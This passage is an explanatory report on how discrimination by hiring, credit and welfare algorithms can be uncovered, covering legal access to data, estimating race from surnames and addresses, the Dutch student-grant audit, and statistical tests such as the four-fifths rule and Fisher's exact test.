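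Only the parties to a lawsuit can use it, though, and they normally have to sue first. The claimant must therefore write a plausible complaint without inside information. Derek Mobley, who sued Workday, had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success. Kim and Eisler recount that the rejections often came outside business hours, and that one arrived less than an hour after he applied. This timing suggested that software had made the decisions. An applicant whom the same software rejected after two weeks would have had less evidence of this.

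Discovery is also slow. Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports that in March 2026, three years after the case began, a judge again let disparate-impact claims against Workday proceed. At the time, the parties were arguing over a joint letter to the court about discovery. Workday said the claimants had filed it without its consent and that it was very different from the last draft Workday had seen.

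Claimants who sue a vendor may also find that it holds the scores while its customers hold the records of whom they interviewed and hired. To get both, they may have to send separate subpoenas to customers that are not parties to the case. Chien and colleagues count more than 10,000 businesses that use Workday's platform.

What the claimants learn may never become public. Courts can issue protective orders that restrict who sees confidential evidence, and most cases that get this far settle. The SafeRent settlement, for example, left no judicial findings that applicants elsewhere could cite.

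### Agency subpoenas

Government agencies can demand records before anyone sues. They use administrative subpoenas and civil investigative demands, which are written orders to produce documents or answer questions. An agency that only suspects discrimination can therefore get the population-wide data that an individual lacks.

New York's Department of Financial Services did this in 2021, after customers complained that the algorithms behind the Apple Card gave women worse credit decisions than men. The bank that issued the card could identify the factors behind its decision for each complainant, such as income, debt and missed payments. The department also ran a regression analysis, which compares applicants while holding other factors constant, and found no unlawful discrimination. The complainants could not have reached that finding themselves, because each knew only their own household's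 credit limits.

An agency still depends on what the company kept and is willing to hand over. Chien and colleagues report that companies often supply incomplete or inconsistent information, sometimes because their documentation is poor and sometimes as a strategy. They also show that an investigation's conclusion can change depending on which groups of people the surviving training and outcome data cover. For example, if a lender has kept full records only for approved applicants, an investigator can study interest rates but not refusals.

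An agency must also be willing to use its power to demand data. Federal agencies under orders to stop using disparate-impact liability have little reason to demand data that would support it, so state agencies with their own discrimination laws may have to do more of the investigating.

### Public mortgage data

Mortgage lending is the main exception to the secrecy. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) requires most US mortgage lenders to report each application, their decision on it, and the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex and income. Regulators publish the records and identify the lender, so a journalist or a rejected applicant can calculate a lender's approval rates without anyone's permission.

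HMDA data helped support a class action against Navy Federal Credit Union, which Chien and colleagues described as ongoing in 2025. Mortgage applicants sued in 2023, alleging that the credit union's underwriting discriminated by race. They cited research that the National Credit Union Administration, the federal regulator of credit unions, had published in November 2022 using HMDA records from 2020 and 2021. That research covered credit unions in general, so it is more background than proof of discrimination by Navy Federal, but claimants can use the same public records to examine a single lender.

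Their main weakness is that the public files leave out credit scores. Suppose a lender approves 90% of applicants with high scores and 30% of those with low scores, whatever their race. If 70% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants have high scores, the lender will approve 72% of white applicants and 54% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.75. An auditor with only the public data cannot distinguish this lender from one that treats equally creditworthy applicants differently. Either lender might face a disparate-impact claim, but the claimant would need discovery to find out whether the practice to challenge is the use of credit scores or something else.

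HMDA data also don't show whether an algorithm or a loan officer made the decision. Claimants can use the data to compare outcomes between groups, which they usually can't do, but the data don't establish what caused any difference.

### The end of federal workforce reports

Employers had a weaker reporting duty. Since 1966, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had collected an annual form, the EEO-1. Private employers with 100 or more employees used it to report how many people they employed in each job category, by race, ethnicity and sex. The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to abolish the requirement, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

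The form could never have shown whether a hiring algorithm discriminated, because it counted employees, not applicants. Two firms that each hired 80 men and 20 women, and had no other workers in that job category, would have filed the same numbers for it even if their selection rates differed. If 800 men and 200 women applied to the first firm, it hired 10% of each group. If 500 men and 500 women applied to the second, it hired 16% of the men and 4% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.25.

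Investigators used the reports to decide where to look. According to NPR, the data were usually not enough to prove discrimination but were often among the first things investigators examined. Karla Gilbride, the commission's general counsel under President Biden, said investigators could quickly see from the data which employers deserved attention.

The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the reports encouraged discrimination. She says that after 2020 some companies used their demographic figures to set diversity targets and paid managers for meeting them. In its July 2026 proposal, the EEOC also objected on constitutional grounds. The government may classify people by race only if the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the commission said that collecting data from all large employers, without any allegation against them, fails that test. The commission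 said it would still request records from individual employers when investigating a charge of discrimination.

The last point is weaker than it seems, because a charge usually starts with a worker who suspects discrimination, and applicants screened out by an algorithm often have no reason to suspect it. A commissioner can file a charge without a worker's complaint, but needs some ground for choosing one employer over another, and the reports previously helped with that choice. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that erasing the data would make discrimination "harder to prove". That seems right, though for hiring algorithms the reports would have provided a lead rather than proof.

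### Consumer-report law and the Eightfold case

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 to find out what a hiring algorithm recorded about them. They contend that the scores produced by Eightfold AI, a hiring platform with customers such as Microsoft and Chevron, are consumer reports. The Act lets people see and dispute the reports that consumer reporting agencies compile on them. An employer that plans to reject someone because of such a report must first give that person a copy.

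Both plaintiffs have backgrounds in science and technology and applied for jobs through web addresses that contained Eightfold's name. Neither got an interview. According to the National Law Review, they allege that Eightfold gathered social media profiles, location data and internet activity, and then gave each candidate a "match score" from zero to five. In *Kistler et al v Eightfold AI Inc complaint* (2026), they say that many applicants may not know the company exists.

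The applicants sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026, and the case later moved to federal court. In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it is not a consumer reporting agency, because it makes software that employers use to analyse, for their own use, information provided by applicants. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reports that Eightfold also denies scraping social media. Whether it did so matters to the legal dispute, because a company that only processes an application form looks much more like a software supplier than one that compiles a dossier from other sources.

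The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, stated in 2024 that the act covered algorithmic scores used in hiring, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025, according to Built In. The applicants now have to persuade the court using the text of the act alone.

The complaint is about secrecy and doesn't allege bias against any group. Even a complete win would close only one of the gaps Kim and Eisler describe. Applicants would learn that Eightfold had scored them and could correct mistakes, but each would still see only one report. They could pool their reports, but those who volunteered would probably differ from those who didn't, for instance by being angrier about a rejection. A pooled sample might therefore suggest a disparity without giving a reliable impact ratio.

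### Access rights in the European Union

Most EU countries have nothing as broad as US discovery, so claimants depend more on rights of access outside court. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets anyone ask an organisation for the personal data it holds on them. The organisation normally has a month to reply. If it made a decision with legal or similarly significant effects by automated means alone, Article 15 also requires it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender draws heavily on the score.

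In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court explained what that information must include. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not, because she could not understand it.

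That kind of explanation could expose a proxy. If an applicant learns that the same finances with a different postcode would have passed, a lawyer has a promising lead. But the applicant still doesn't know how other applicants fared, and an employer may reply that a person made the final decision, so the duty to explain the logic does not apply. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed letting organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies could try to use such a rule against claimants who are collecting evidence.

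Researchers have a separate route to data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks, including harm to the right to non-discrimination. The detailed rules for requesting non-public data took effect in October 2025. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge.

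Article 40 could greatly improve studies of job advertising. The researchers who tested Facebook's ad delivery could study only the campaigns they had paid for, whereas under Article 40 a researcher could ask for delivery data on real employers' campaigns. The rule covers Facebook and LinkedIn because they are large enough, but it does not cover a bank's credit model or an employer's private screening tool. A rejected applicant also cannot use it to gather evidence for a claim.

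Article 77 of the AI Act covers some of the systems that Article 40 does not. It gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, access to the documents that the act requires for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and credit scoring. If a body can't tell from the documents whether a system has broken discrimination law, it can ask the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act, to organise a technical test, in effect a form of query access that doesn't require a lawsuit.

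However, the documents mostly cover how a provider designed and tested the system, not whom a given employer rejected. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but many discrimination cases take longer than that to begin. The act's duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. A delay would make Article 77 much less useful in the meantime, because providers may have no documents to show until they are required to write them. The Commission also proposed that equality bodies get documents through the market surveillance authority.

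### Trade secrets

Companies object to many of these requests, arguing that their models are trade secrets. The objection has some force, because a competitor could use the source code to copy a scoring model that a vendor may have spent years building, and applicants who know the exact formula may tailor their answers to it. Even query access carries some risk, since someone who can submit unlimited cases may be able to train a close imitation.

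Trade secrecy is a better reason to limit who sees the evidence than to withhold it. In US litigation, a protective order can restrict access to a model to the lawyers and their experts, who may have to inspect it on a computer that the company controls. Similarly, under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The judgment also rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

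Article 40 of the Digital Services Act and Article 78 of the AI Act, both of which Cen and Alur quote, require authorities to protect trade secrets in the data they receive, which implies that the authorities will receive the data. Platforms can resist requests from researchers somewhat more. They can ask for a request to be changed if it would expose confidential information, but they must propose another way to provide suitable data.

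Much of what claimants need at the start has only a weak claim to being a trade secret. An impact ratio, for example, reveals nothing about how a model works. The trade secret objection is more serious later, when a claimant wants to show that a different model would do the job as well with a smaller disparity, because that may require the training data and the model itself.

How much a company gains from secrecy also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur explain this with hypothesis tests, in which a starting assumption stands unless the data are strong enough to reject it. If the test assumes that the system complies with the law, an auditor without data can't prove otherwise and the company wins. If it assumes the system doesn't comply, the company must produce the data or lose.

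US disparate-impact claims begin with the first assumption. EU law does too, but a company's refusal to disclose information can count against it. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant asked whether the employer had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could treat the employer's refusal to provide any as one of the facts from which it may presume discrimination.

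### Making disclosure routine

Kim and Eisler propose three reforms, none of which would change what counts as discrimination. The reforms would let testers with fictitious profiles bring claims over algorithms, require deployers to report outcomes by protected group, and give regulators a right to obtain aggregate results. That right would not extend to source code, which avoids most of the trade-secret dispute.

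Existing rules fall short of this. Kim and Eisler point out that California requires businesses to assess the risks of some automated systems before using them, but businesses send the state only summaries and executives' attestations. The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but doesn't require them to report outcomes regularly afterwards.

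They model the reporting duty on the EEO-1, which the EEOC voted to abolish about three months after their essay appeared. Congress could create a new duty, but the commission's constitutional objection would probably apply to it too, since employers would again have to sort people by race. HMDA would be a better model anyway, because it covers applications and refusals as well as approvals. A hiring equivalent would also need to record the date, the software version, the cut-off and any human override. Those fields would let an investigator separate the software's effect from the recruiters' in the example above.

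Such reports would also need each applicant's race, sex or other protected characteristic, and many companies have never recorded it.

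## How can disparities be measured when race or sex was not recorded?

The law often stops organisations from asking about race or sex. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex. Home loans are the main exception, so a bank may know its approval rates by race for mortgages but not for car loans. A lender may also collect this information to test its own compliance.

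Insurers mostly don't ask about race either. Chien and colleagues describe a case, settled in 2007, over allegedly discriminatory premiums at Allstate. The company kept no record of its policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the people who might have a claim.

Article 9 of the EU's GDPR prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. Age and gender are not special categories, as Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues note in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). A European employer can therefore usually compare its selection rates for men and women, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups, or disabled and non-disabled applicants.

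The AI Act's exception for detecting and correcting bias originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced it with Article 4a, which also covers deployers of those systems and providers and deployers of other AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The regulation also delayed the deadlines for high-risk systems.

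Organisations may use the exception only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must control and document access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. They must also not give other parties access to the data, so an employer can test itself but, on a plain reading, can't rely on Article 4a to give applicants' ethnicity to a university or a claimant's expert. The article allows deployers to look for bias but does not require them to.

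### Estimating race from a surname and an address

US auditors who lack records of race usually estimate it from surnames and addresses, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, used BISG because California does not collect race when people register to vote. In its settlement over housing advertisements, Meta also agreed to use a version of BISG.

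The method starts with the surname. Census tables give the share of people with each surname who belong to each group, written P(race | surname). Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, then brings in the area where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race, surname) ÷ P(area | surname)

The census does not publish the middle term, the chance that, say, a Black person with a particular surname lives in a particular area. BISG replaces it with P(area | race), the share of the whole racial group that lives there. The last term is the same for every group, so BISG just multiplies the other two and scales the results to add up to 1.

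Suppose that 30% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 70% are White, and that the applicant's area is home to 0.04% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its White residents.

- Black: 0.3 × 0.0004 = 0.00012
- White: 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00007

The probability that the applicant is Black is 0.00012 ÷ 0.00019, or about 0.63. The surname alone suggested that the applicant was White, but adding the address makes it more likely that the applicant is Black. Even so, an area with these figures would have slightly more White residents than Black ones, because the United States has nearly five times as many White residents.

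Estimating race from surname and area works only if the two are unrelated among people of the same race, as Greengard and Gelman (2023) explain in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*. This assumption is often false. Vietnamese and Korean Americans, for example, both count as Asian but have different surnames and often live in different places. Greengard and Gelman correct for this with voter lists, which show which surnames occur where.

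*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer surnames. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), a paper on measuring bias at LinkedIn, says that BISG also works less well for younger people and describes an extension that adds first names. First names are also the usual basis for estimating sex, but neither names nor addresses reveal much about disability.

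### From probabilities to selection rates

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from each of two areas. In Northside, 80% of the applicants are Black and 20% are White, and in Southside the shares are reversed. The auditor knows these percentages but not any individual applicant's race. The employer selects 44% of Northside's applicants and 56% of Southside's.

Those figures could come from an employer that favours Southside but treats Black and White applicants from the same area alike. They could also come from one that ignores area and selects 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants in every area.

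| | Black selection rate | White selection rate | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, if the employer selects by area | 46.4% | 53.6% | 7.2 | 0.87 |
| Truth, if the employer selects by race | 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.67 |
| Estimate from each person's likeliest group | 44% | 56% | 12 | 0.79 |
| Estimate weighted by probability | 46.4% | 53.6% | 7.2 | 0.87 |

If each person is assigned to their most likely group, everyone in Northside is counted as Black and everyone in Southside as White. This exaggerates the racial gap for the employer that selects by area, because it treats the whole difference between areas as a difference between races. It understates the gap for the employer that selects by race, because each assigned group includes 200 people from the other group.

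Weighting avoids this forced choice by counting each Northside applicant as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one. This gives the right answer for the employer that selects by area, but it finds only 7.2 of the 20 points for the employer that selects by race. The method assumes that Black and White applicants from the same area have the same chance of selection, which excludes the kind of discrimination that an auditor may most want to find.

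*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports that BISG's errors are often correlated with the outcome under study, which generally makes disparities look smaller than they are. The paper's alternative, BIRDiE, compares people with different surnames in the same place. Suppose the employer selects 42% of Northside applicants with one set of surnames, who are 90% Black, and 50% of those with another set, who are 50% Black. The Black share differs by 40 points and the selection rate by 8 points, which implies a gap of 20 points between Black and White applicants (8 ÷ 0.4). This is the correct answer for the employer that selects by race.

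BIRDiE assumes that surnames have no effect of their own on the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. This is reasonable for a credit model that is not given names, but doubtful for a language model that processes a whole résumé, including the name.

Bounds avoid choosing between these assumptions by giving the full range of answers that fit the data. The employer selected 440 people from Northside, where only 200 applicants were White, so at least 240 of those selected were Black. It might have selected none or all of Southside's 200 Black applicants. Across both areas, the selection rate for Black applicants could therefore be from 24% to 64%. The gap could be 52 points against them or 28 points in their favour, a range too wide to be very useful.

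Better estimates of race narrow the range. If Northside's applicants were 95% Black and Southside's 5%, and the selection rates were unchanged, the gap would be between 2 and 22 points, so the auditor could be sure of its direction. If the auditor can also rule out that the employer favoured Black applicants within either area, the gap in the original example must be at least 7.2 points, which is the weighted estimate, and a claimant could present that estimate as a minimum.

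All these calculations treat the probabilities as correct. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) points out that the confidence intervals researchers usually report leave out the uncertainty in the race estimates, so the results look more precise than they are. It proposes a way to approximate this uncertainty from information the Census Bureau publishes.

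### How accurate BISG is

Elliott and colleagues, who introduced BISG in 2009, checked its estimates against the self-reported race of about 1.9 million members of a national health plan and found a correlation of 0.76. When comparing a person from a given group with a person from outside it, BISG gave the group member the higher probability of belonging about 93% of the time. It did poorly for Native American and multiracial people.

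Baines and Courchane got much worse results from BISG in a 2014 study for a lenders' trade association. When they counted mortgage applicants as Black only if the estimated probability was at least 80%, the method identified fewer than a quarter of the Black applicants.

These results are compatible because BISG can rank people well by how likely they are to be Black and still give most Black people a probability below 80%. Those above that cut-off tend to live in heavily Black neighbourhoods and have distinctive surnames. If they are also poorer than other Black applicants, a lender's approval rate for them will be a poor estimate of its approval rate for all Black applicants.

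BISG is better suited to measuring a disparity between groups than to deciding which group a person belongs to. This matters in class actions because, as Chien and colleagues note, courts want a clear method of identifying the people affected. A 0.63 probability that an applicant belongs to a group can contribute to an estimate for 10,000 applicants, but it is a poor basis for paying that applicant compensation.

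### Surveys and trusted third parties

An alternative is to ask people their race or sex, where the law allows it, and let them decline. Self-reports are more accurate than guesses from surnames, and they can also cover disability and religion. But people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose an employer selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, then surveys all the applicants. If 80% of the successful applicants and 40% of the rejected ones in each group reply, the survey will show selection rates of 75% and 57%. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.76, even though the two groups had the same response rates for each outcome.

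Asking before the decision removes this bias, but the answers can still be biased if people who expect discrimination are less willing to state their race. It also isn't possible in an audit of past decisions.

Having a trusted third party collect the data can reduce the fear of misuse. Applicants give their race to an independent body, and the employer sends that body its decisions and gets back only totals for each group. The third party can also add a little random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's answer. This noise can ruin the result for a small group, because an error of five people matters far more in a group of 20 than in a group of 1,000.

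For a basic comparison of selection rates, accurate totals may be both safer to share and more useful than altered individual records. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage. They found that removing or anonymising parts of the individual records could greatly increase the error in measured disparities.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

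Auditors can also link decisions to official statistics that already include people's backgrounds. The Netherlands did this with fraud checks by DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 DUO used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. The profile was a simple points system rather than machine learning. It gave higher scores to students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived close to their parents. DUO's staff then chose whom to investigate from the ranked list.

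DUO did not record students' migration background, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). In 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had helped in fraud cases had a migration background. The figure was alarming, but students who find a lawyer may not be typical of those DUO checked. DUO hired the non-profit Algorithm Audit to investigate, but *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), its report, could not measure the disparity because the national statistics office had not yet supplied the data. The accounting firm PwC had only migration figures by postcode. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before anyone had direct figures.

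Statistics Netherlands supplied the figures that May. It had data on where students and their parents were born, and it sent totals to DUO and Algorithm Audit for 1,401 groups of students, such as those in a given risk category. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld results for the smallest groups. The figures covered everyone who received the grant on the chosen dates, so the comparison did not require drawing a sample or estimating anyone's ethnicity.

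Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that 22% of the 248,650 students with the grant in February 2014 had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. These students made up 36% of those the profile rated high-risk and 63% of the 2,810 whom staff chose for a check. The profile rated them high-risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff chose them 6.2 times as often. They were also 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse.

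The staff's choices added substantially to the disparity. Even among students the profile rated high-risk, staff chose those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced and did not establish the cause. Staff also considered the distance to the parents' home, which the risk score already included, and this double counting probably contributed.

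The 2019 figures show the risk of auditing only the algorithm. That year, when most recipients were vocational students, the profile rated students with a non-European background high-risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin, yet staff chose them 3.6 times as often. Part of the explanation is that DUO often didn't know where the parents of students born outside Europe lived, so the profile put those students in an "unknown" category.

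The linked data also showed that education level and distance from parents were proxies for a non-European background. In 2014, 63% of students at the lowest levels of vocational education had a non-European background, against 13% of university students. Students who lived near their parents were also more likely to have such a background. The third criterion, age, only partly offset the other two: the profile gave younger students more points, and students with a non-European background tended to be older.

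The data could not show whether one group misused the grant more than another, because DUO mostly found misuse among the students it chose to check, and its random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017 were too small to compare groups. In 2014, the checks as a whole found misuse in 38.9% of cases, compared with 3.6% under random selection, but the random samples did not consistently support using education or age as selection criteria.

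The government announced a €61 million compensation plan. The Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had also breached the GDPR, because it had no objective justification for treating students differently. According to DataGuidance, DUO checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022.

Holstege and colleagues later used the case to test a method that needs no data on protected characteristics. Their software grouped 214,599 students into clusters by education, age and distance to find those with unusual rates of high-risk labels. In one cluster, the profile had rated 50% of students high-risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. The national statistics suggested that about 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, against 10% and 17% in the others. The software identified the affected group, but the official data were needed to show that ethnicity was involved.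 Clustering can therefore help auditors decide what to investigate, but it can't replace linkage.

Linking decisions to official records has limits too. Birthplace is not the same as ethnicity, and the Dutch figures count migrants' grandchildren as being of Dutch origin. Linkage also needs an official body with suitable records and an organisation willing to share its decisions. The United States has no general population register like the Dutch one, and a rejected applicant can't make an employer send its files to a statistics office.

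### The privacy objection

People can use records of ethnicity, religion or disability to discriminate as well as to detect discrimination. The Dutch have particular reason to worry about this, because the German occupiers found Jews through population registers that recorded religion. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected to the plan to widen the AI Act's exception because the plan made sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. The forum considered this especially dangerous for groups that already face discrimination.

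EU data protection bodies took a milder position in January 2026. The National Law Review reports that they wanted any such processing to remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The conditions in Article 4a largely meet that request. Privacy rules may still loosen elsewhere. EU member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position for a separate data law that would weaken data protection, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

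Estimating ethnicity doesn't avoid the objection, because people never agreed to the guess, usually don't know about it and can't correct it. In Europe, the estimate may also fall under Article 9 of the GDPR, since the Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive characteristic can count as special category data.

DUO didn't know the backgrounds of the students it investigated, but this did not protect them. Its criteria disadvantaged them anyway, and the missing records made this harder to prove. The audit gave DUO only totals, which shows that an auditor can measure a disparity without giving the organisation a list of people's ethnicities.

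That reply is weaker when an auditor needs more detail than totals provide. Holstege and colleagues note that, with only totals, they could not precisely analyse how risk labels, clusters and migration background were related. That analysis requires individual records, but the statistics office already holds them and could do it. The EDF's complaint about duties is harder to answer, because Article 4a lets a deployer collect sensitive data to look for bias, but a deployer that would rather not know can choose not to collect it.

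## Which statistical tests show that outcomes differ by group?

An auditor who has the decision on each applicant and the applicant's recorded or estimated group can run several kinds of test, and a system can pass one and fail another. The auditor can measure the gap in outcomes between groups, test whether chance could have produced it, check whether it remains among similar applicants, or check whether the decisions were right.

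In a hypothetical example, a small employer selects 10 of 20 male applicants and 7 of 20 female applicants. A large employer selects 50% of 50,000 male applicants and 48% of 50,000 female applicants.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 15 points | 2 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| z | 0.96 | 6.3 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if sex made no difference | 34% | About 1 in 4 billion |
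| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.33 to 1.47 | 0.95 to 0.97 |

### The four-fifths rule

An employer fails the four-fifths rule if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The small employer fails and the large one passes. Four federal agencies adopted this threshold in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which the government has since withdrawn, because they wanted a practical way to decide which employers to examine. If an employer's test had no adverse impact, the employer did not have to validate it by showing through technical studies that it was related to the job. Validation was expensive, so employers had a strong reason to stay above the threshold.

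It was never a rule of law. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain that a court may find disparate impact when the ratio is above 0.8 and may reject a claim when it is lower. The guidelines themselves allowed for smaller differences to count, and for larger ones not to count when few people were involved. In 1988 the Supreme Court said that the rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. (Chien and colleagues write that the Court endorsed it in *Griggs*, but that decision came seven years before the guidelines.)

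The most obvious defect is that the calculation does not account for the number of applicants. If the small employer had selected one more woman, its ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and it would have passed.

The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, with one that hires 90% and 73%, a ratio of 0.81. Only the selective employer fails the four-fifths rule. But if each had 1,000 Black applicants, closing the gap would give them 5 more jobs at the selective employer and 170 more at the other. The employer that passes also has the larger disparity in rejection rates, since it rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white ones.

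### The two-proportion z-test

The z-test asks how surprising a gap would be if both groups really had the same chance of selection. It divides the gap by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The small employer selected 17 of 40 people, or 42.5%, so the denominator is 15.6 percentage points. The gap was 15 points, which gives a z of 0.96. Statisticians usually call a result significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5% of the time.

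A low z doesn't show that the small employer is fair. Suppose its process gives men a 50% chance of selection and women a 35% chance. With 20 applicants of each sex, the test would detect this difference only about 15% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an auditor would need about 170 men and 170 women. Because the test assumes equal treatment unless the data show otherwise, it often misses real disparities at employers with few applicants.

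The large employer's z of 6.3, by contrast, rules out chance for practical purposes, but the gap is only 2 points. Raghavan and Kim warn that with enough real-world data, a test will detect small, idiosyncratic differences that may not warrant legal action. A significant result can therefore reflect sample size as much as the employer's behaviour.

Statistical significance is about whether a gap is real. Practical significance is about whether the gap is large enough to matter, which no formula can decide. A gap of only 2 points means that 1,000 fewer women were selected. A confidence interval is more useful than a ratio or a z alone because it gives the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. This range is narrow and entirely above 0.8 for the large employer, but for the small one it includes both severe discrimination against women and a clear advantage for them.

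The test also assumes that the decisions are independent. An auditor who counted Derek Mobley's many applications through Workday as coming from different people would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

### Fisher's exact test

The z-test relies on a bell curve, which is a rough approximation when numbers are small. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting possibilities. It takes the 17 places at the small employer as fixed and asks how often women would get 7 or fewer if the employer handed out the places at random. The probability that exactly *k* places go to women is:

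C(20, *k*) × C(20, 17 − *k*) ÷ C(40, 17)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. Adding the results for *k* from 0 to 7 gives 26%. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur 52% of the time, so the exact test gives even less evidence of a difference than the z-test.

Even an exact test can miss discrimination in a small sample. If nine men and three women apply for six jobs and the employer hires only men, the result is not significant at the usual 5% level, because a random draw would exclude all three women 9% of the time. *Statistical Testing of Peremptory Challenge Data for Possible Discrimination* (2016) reports the same weakness in jury selection, where lawyers may reject a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. The paper describes Fisher's test as appropriate for such cases, but the small numbers limit the test's power to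 detect a system in which minority jurors have two or three times the odds of rejection.

### Standard deviations in court

US courts often express the same idea in standard deviations, which measure how far results usually stray from what is expected. The practice goes back to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a Texas county had kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the population, so a random draw of the 870 people summoned over 11 years would have included about 688 of them, but the actual number was 339.

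If 870 people are drawn at random from a population in which a group makes up 79.1%, the standard deviation of the number drawn from that group is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12. The shortfall of 349 people in *Castaneda* was therefore about 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote in a footnote that for large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random. *Castaneda* was a constitutional case about intentional discrimination, but the footnote has since influenced employment cases.

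"Two or three" standard deviations is a wide range. Chance alone produces a gap of at least two standard deviations, in either direction, about 5% of the time, and a gap of at least three about 0.3% of the time. The Court has not treated either two or three standard deviations as a strict cut-off.

Courts also differ over practical significance. Chien and colleagues say that courts generally require it as well as statistical significance. Raghavan and Kim, who seem closer to the truth, say only that some courts ask about it. They cite *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), in which Black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. More than 98% of Black officers and more than 99% of white officers passed, an impact ratio of about 0.99. A federal appeals court still found that the officers had established the first step of a disparate-impact claim, because the difference was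 statistically significant. In that court, the large employer's ratio of 0.96 would not protect it.

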